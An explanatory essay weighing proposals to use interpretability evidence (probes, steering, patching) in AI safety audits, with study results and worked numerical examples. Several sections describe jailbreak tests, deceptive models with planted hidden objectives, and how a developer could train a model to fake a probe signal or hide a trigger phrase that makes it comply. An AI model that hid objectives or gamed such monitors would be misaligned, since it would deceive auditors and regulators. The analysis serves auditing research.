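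The minimum scores are less demanding than they look. The minimum AUROC comes from a 2025 study of strategic deception, in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Suppose 100 of a million replies are deceptive. At that false alarm rate, a probe that catches 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. The probe in the triage study would have met this minimum, although the model it was applied to missed many hazards.

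How strict the 1.5σ limit is depends on what σ measures. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests on average, and the rate varies between batches of 100 requests with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, removal only has to lower refusals to about 96% to meet the limit. Removing random components might lower them as much, and the pilot does not require control components of the kind *SteerCheck* uses. Any positive difference passes the before-and-after comparison, and chance would produce one about half the time if training had changed nothing.

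A deeper problem is that the first element limits the pilot to bounded claims about behaviour that the verifier can check on examples. Refusing requests for help with biological weapons is one such claim, but behavioural tests already provide much of the evidence for it. "The model has no hidden objective" is outside the pilot's scope unless someone turns it into a behaviour that can be checked this way. The research agenda *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can verify the absence of specific harmful mechanisms. The pilot could show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it would leave most of the gap that motivated it unfilled.

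### Replacing one fragile assurance with another

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence may be fragile in the same way. A probe can score well on every rerun, and removing a component can have a predictable effect, even if neither the probe nor the component has much to do with what keeps the model safe. Regulators would then have the same weak support as before, but a causal explanation would make it look stronger.

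They reply that the three results can be checked against one another. None is decisive, but agreement among them is better evidence than any one alone. They also make the proposal conditional on the pilot. If it fails to make internal evidence reproducible, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

The agreement is stronger evidence if the results can fail independently. Suppose each has a 20% chance of passing when it should not. All three would wrongly pass in 0.8% of cases (0.2³) if their errors were independent, but in as many as 20% if one flaw affected all three. In the triage example, a developer might build the probe, the patching experiment and the training comparison from the same emergency messages. If those messages mostly come from panicking patients, all three results could be about panic, and their agreement would not be further evidence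 for the label "hazard".

Rerunning the developer's code would reproduce this flaw along with the numbers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of confirming an approach the company has chosen. In the pilot, the verifier controls the test examples and minimum scores, but the developer builds the probe and chooses the components. Letting the verifier build a second probe from its own contrast pairs would make the evidence more independent. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) go further, calling for continuous, collaborative review of interpretability research itself before people rely on it for safety or governance.

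### Authorising a use without explaining the mechanism

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that societies should authorise AI systems the way hospitals authorise surgeons. A hospital relies on exams, supervised practice and records of a surgeon's results, without needing a theory of how she thinks, and can withdraw her permission to operate if those results are poor. They accept that evidence about a model's internals can be useful, but consider it a fallacy to make it the decisive condition for deployment.

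They argue in part that authorisation has to be for a particular use, because a model can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. A hospital could not tell from a general explanation of how a model works whether the model would be good at the hospital's own task.

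Konrad and colleagues require six properties of any high-stakes use. They also rate how well existing, mainly American, rules provide for each one:

| Property | Question | Medicine | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | How much real use falls within the authorised task? | High | High |
| Independent checks | Can someone check the outputs? | High | Medium |
| Monitoring | Would anyone notice failures after release? | Low | Low |
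| Accountability | Who is responsible? | High | High |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Medium | High |
| Revocation | What would lead to withdrawal, and who decides? | Medium | Medium |

For a specific product, each property v counts as 1 if it is present and properly documented, and as 0 if it is not. The overall result is the smallest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

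A single zero blocks authorisation, whatever the other scores. This standard is demanding. The paper cites a review in which only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had documents describing a prospective study of performance after release. Konrad and colleagues say that a lack of such monitoring would be enough to block a device.

A steering result cannot satisfy any of the six properties by itself. A bank might understand exactly why its loan assistant refuses applicants and still give them no way to appeal. The paper cites the 53-point gap from the triage study to show that understanding does not guarantee control, but that figure compares two different measures. The conclusion does not depend on it, because explaining a fault and correcting it are separate tasks.

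The comparison with surgeons has limits. A surgeon's mistakes affect only her own patients, whereas a model used by a thousand practices can make the same mistake in all of them on the same day. Monitoring also takes time. Suppose a practice receives one emergency message a day and an update lowers the share the assistant escalates from 90% to 80%. The practice would need about 70 days for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and by then the assistant would have missed about 7 more emergencies than it would have without the update. Pooling the records of 50 practices would give the same chance of detection in less than two days, but the assistant would still have missed about 7 extra emergencies across those practices.

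Monitoring and withdrawal are harder to defend when the first failure could be catastrophic. Konrad and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that internal evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. They object only to making such evidence a general condition for deployment.

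For most claims about the triage assistant or the loan assistant, then, they would ask for similar evidence to Seth and Sankarapu. Both sides would use outputs to check the share of emergencies escalated or the treatment of matched applicants. They differ mainly over claims about the underlying model, which a practice or bank usually has to get from the developer.

### Eight requirements, two of them unmet

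*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 conference paper, holds internal evidence to a higher standard than the pilot does. It agrees that behavioural tests alone cannot provide the guarantees regulators want in medicine, law and finance, and sets eight requirements for what an auditor would have to understand about a model's internals. Under these requirements, experts in the field define the safety property, and technical auditors find and validate the circuit responsible, meaning the group of components that together perform a computation. Someone then has to translate the explanation back into the experts' terms and estimate how much it covers. If the developer makes a correction, auditors check that it lasts and has no harmful side effects.

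According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot automatically find circuits in large models, or translate what they find, faithfully and with measured coverage, into the concepts doctors or lenders use.

The coverage requirement would have improved the triage argument. Suppose nurses define the property as "escalates possible heart attacks whatever the patient's tone", and auditors find a circuit that accounts for 150 of the 180 emergencies the assistant escalated, a coverage of 83%. The assistant escalated the other 30 for reasons nobody has identified, so the developer cannot use the circuit to predict how it will treat messages like those 30. Justification J1, which relies on a cause that does not depend on wording, could then support a claim about most messages but not all.

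Even 100% coverage would apply only to the messages in the sample, and it would leave out emergencies the assistant missed unless the auditors included them. A useful coverage estimate therefore has to come from new cases and include failures as well as successes.

An auditor who applied this standard strictly would reject nearly all current internal evidence as proof of how large models work, but could still accept it for narrower purposes, such as finding a suspicious behaviour to test in other ways.

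### Does internal evidence add to behavioural tests?

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared steering and probes with methods that use only a model's text. Their first experiment tested ways of making three small models refuse harmful requests. The main rival to steering was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers attacked each model with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safeguards. They repeated the attacks after further training on harmless data, as might happen when a customer adapts a model. These are the average results for one jailbreak:

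| Method | Attacks that succeeded | After further training | Harmless requests refused before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 73.5% | 20.5% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 27.7% |
| CAA steering | 40.7% | 73.9% | 21.7% |
| Steering with probe directions | 40.9% | 73.5% | 20.3% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 28.1% |

CAA, the most common steering method in the experiments described earlier, gave almost no protection. Flow-based steering, a newer method, helped somewhat and could match DPO when the training examples were few but good. DPO worked best but lost much of its effect after the harmless training. A bank that adapts a purchased model should therefore repeat its safety tests, whichever method the developer used.

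The second experiment compared probes with monitors that read only the text of a conversation. On complete replies from a model with 32 billion weights, the best text monitor had an AUROC of 0.996 and the best probe had 0.982. The difference was larger in practice, when alarm thresholds were set with the intention of giving 5% false alarms. The text monitor caught 96.8% of harmful replies and raised false alarms on 5.6% of safe ones, while the probe caught 98.6% but raised false alarms on 19.0%. While replies were still being written, another probe raised false alarms on only 1.7% of safe replies, compared with 5.8% for the text monitor, but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones. Probes also need very little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much.

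These scores do not show whether a probe adds anything to a text monitor. Suppose the text monitor misses 10 of 200 harmful replies. A weaker probe would be very valuable if it caught 8 of those 10, but a stronger one would add nothing if it missed all 10. An audit would need to report how often each method caught what the other had missed.

In a third experiment, Guan and colleagues used a probe to block harmful replies from a DPO model that had lost much of its protection. Successful attacks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. This is weaker support for internal evidence than it appears, because the probe read the activations of a different model from the one it was protecting. The researchers ran the finished replies of the protected model, which has 14 billion weights, through a larger model and probed the larger model's activations,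 so the probe was in effect a text monitor. Ordinary text monitors also reduced successful attacks when the researchers used them to trigger blocking.

The study tested safeguards, not evidence for an audit, and the harm was visible in the text. Text monitors should do well in such cases, so we can infer little about hidden objectives from the results. Seth and Sankarapu cite other work on internal states that outputs do not reveal. In one 2025 study, probes on reasoning models detected an intention to refuse that dropped sharply just before the answer. The probe helps to explain the failure, but an auditor who reads the answer can already see that the model complied. The deception probes and the 2025 audit with a planted objective are more relevant. The field still lacks a test that gives all auditors the same data and varies only their access to activations.

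### Whether reviewers notice irrelevant evidence

Internal evidence can also make an audit worse if reviewers trust it without checking that it is relevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this on 60 passages from laws and policies on AI. A language model with 7 billion weights acted as the auditor. It wrote a report on the obligations, rights and exceptions in each passage, citing evidence for its findings. It did this under ten conditions, producing 600 reports.

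The passage and instructions stayed the same, and only the supporting evidence changed. In some conditions the auditor received notes on the passage itself. In others it received internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, that had processed the passage. This included SAE features with their labels, logit-lens readings and results of steering. In a control condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and nobody told the auditor. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5:

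| Evidence | Correctness | Claims tied to the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When the evidence came from the wrong case, all 60 reports received the highest possible misuse score, 5, because they relied badly on irrelevant evidence. Of these, 39 also scored at least 4 for correctness, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A hurried reader would probably have accepted the 39, because their conclusions were mostly right.

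The number of citations did not indicate whether the internal evidence was relevant. Reports cited about 10 pieces of evidence on average in either case, compared with about 4 when the auditor had only notes on the passage. The auditor cited evidence with readable labels more often. It cited 93% of the SAE features available to it but only 3% of the steering results. When the features came from the wrong case, it cited 96% of them.

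Combining notes and internal evidence produced the most useful reports, but this package was also the largest, so the improvement may not be due to the combination. The misuse score of 1.00 for notes alone was almost automatic, since those reports had no internal evidence to misuse. The task also gave internal evidence little chance to help because the answer was in the passage, whereas an audit for hidden objectives has no such text. The study used one small model as its auditor and did not test whether human auditors make the same mistake.

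In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers who used steering to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. They did not try to mislead the participants. In one task, CLIP relied on words written over a picture instead of what the picture showed. In the other, changing a person's gender moved the model's guess towards a lower-status job. The participants first saw a ranked list of the components that had influenced each prediction, then could weaken or strengthen those components and watch the prediction change.

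All eight corrected both faults. Before steering, two had expressed strong trust, based on how plausible the explanations seemed. After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded. Five volunteered that their causal conclusions had limits. Three worried that changing one component would affect others, and three warned that correcting a single image does not show that the correction works elsewhere. One considered the method too uncertain for medical uses where lives are at stake.

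These are sensible reactions, but the tasks were easy and always came in the same order, so participants may have just become more familiar with the tool. Their success is also weak evidence that they had found the true cause. One participant corrected the overwritten picture on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem. If each component has a 20% chance of changing a borderline prediction by accident, trying four gives a 59% chance that at least one will. A reviewer who sees a prediction change needs to know how many other components would have changed it too.

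An auditor could test for both mistakes before relying on internal evidence. The triage developer could prepare two versions of its safety case, one with the real steering results and one with results from an unrelated direction under the same labels. If clinicians and regulators are equally confident whichever version they read, their judgement does not depend on the steering results.

### Training a model to pass

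If internal evidence could decide whether a product reaches the market, developers would have a reason to train models to produce it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to have a clear internal signal for a probe to find, even if that signal did nothing to keep the model safe in use. They chose three kinds of result partly to make this harder.

Patching does expose the simplest kind of planted signal, one that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose a developer trains a model to set one number in its activations to 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A probe would classify the requests almost perfectly, but if later layers don't use the number, removing it leaves refusals unchanged. The developer could then train the model to refuse only when the number is 1. Now the patching experiment succeeds, and the comparison shows that the signal appeared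 during safety training. The signal also affects refusals, at least on the tested requests.

The developer could still leave in a secret phrase that sets the number to 0 and makes the model comply. The three results would reveal it only if the verifier happened to include that phrase. Behavioural tests have the same weakness. Internal evidence would therefore make cheating take more work, but it would not extend the guarantee to untested inputs, which was the main reason for wanting such evidence.

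Teams may mislead auditors unintentionally more often than they commit fraud. For example, a team might try many probes and report the best, or keep adjusting its training until the model passes. Guan and colleagues also cite work in which probes failed because attackers disguised activations, and other work in which probes failed because real use differed from the probes' training data. Their own attacks did not adapt to the safeguards, so the results above may be too favourable to every method they tested.

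*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting audit criteria against gaming. A verifier can do this and still announce minimum scores in advance, as in the pilot, if it keeps the test prompts secret. Konrad and colleagues similarly suggest open scoring rules, with private tests where the material is sensitive. The verifier should also record a digital fingerprint of the weights before it reveals which layers and prompts it will use, so that the developer cannot adjust the model to fit them. Every model would need new prompts, because a developer that has seen the old ones can train on them.

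### Results that would move each side

Seth and Sankarapu name three developments over the next two or three years that would make them substantially revise their position:

- Behavioural tests routinely catch hidden objectives before release, without internal evidence.
- Pilots show that their three kinds of internal result distinguish a safe model from a skilfully deceptive one no better than good behavioural tests do.
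- Oversight bodies routinely accept documented processes as sufficient support for claims that a catastrophic risk is absent.

One of these would suggest that the gap is temporary, and the other two would suggest that their proposal is misdirected. The third is a weaker test than the others because a regulator can accept evidence that isn't good enough.

An experiment could settle the second. Researchers could train 100 models, plant a concealed objective in 50 of them, and have two groups of auditors examine all 100. Both groups would have the same training data and the same time for behavioural tests, but only one could read and change activations. Invented results show what to look for:

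| Possible outcome | Objectives found without activations | Objectives found with activations | False alarms without activations | False alarms with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evidence helps | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| It adds nothing | 20 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| It only raises suspicion | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

For some of the 50 planted objectives, the model should also be trained to hide the objective from probes. If access to activations helps auditors only with models that lack this training, they could use it to catch accidents but not deception.

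The first outcome should also matter to Konrad and colleagues, since they already accept internal evidence where it is the only reliable signal. Their wider position would be hard to defend if products with all six properties kept failing in ways that monitoring detected too late but an internal test would have caught before release. It would gain support if monitoring and withdrawal limited the harm from nearly all such failures.

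*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* suggests a more technical test. Someone would have to find a circuit in a large model automatically, explain it in terms that a clinician or loan officer uses, and state the explanation's coverage in advance. If the stated coverage were 85%, the explanation should correctly predict about 850 of the triage assistant's next 1,000 decisions. It should also do better than a simple rule based on the words in each message. If 90% of messages are routine, predicting "queue" every time could be right more than 85% of the time, so the auditor would need separate figures for emergencies and routine messages.
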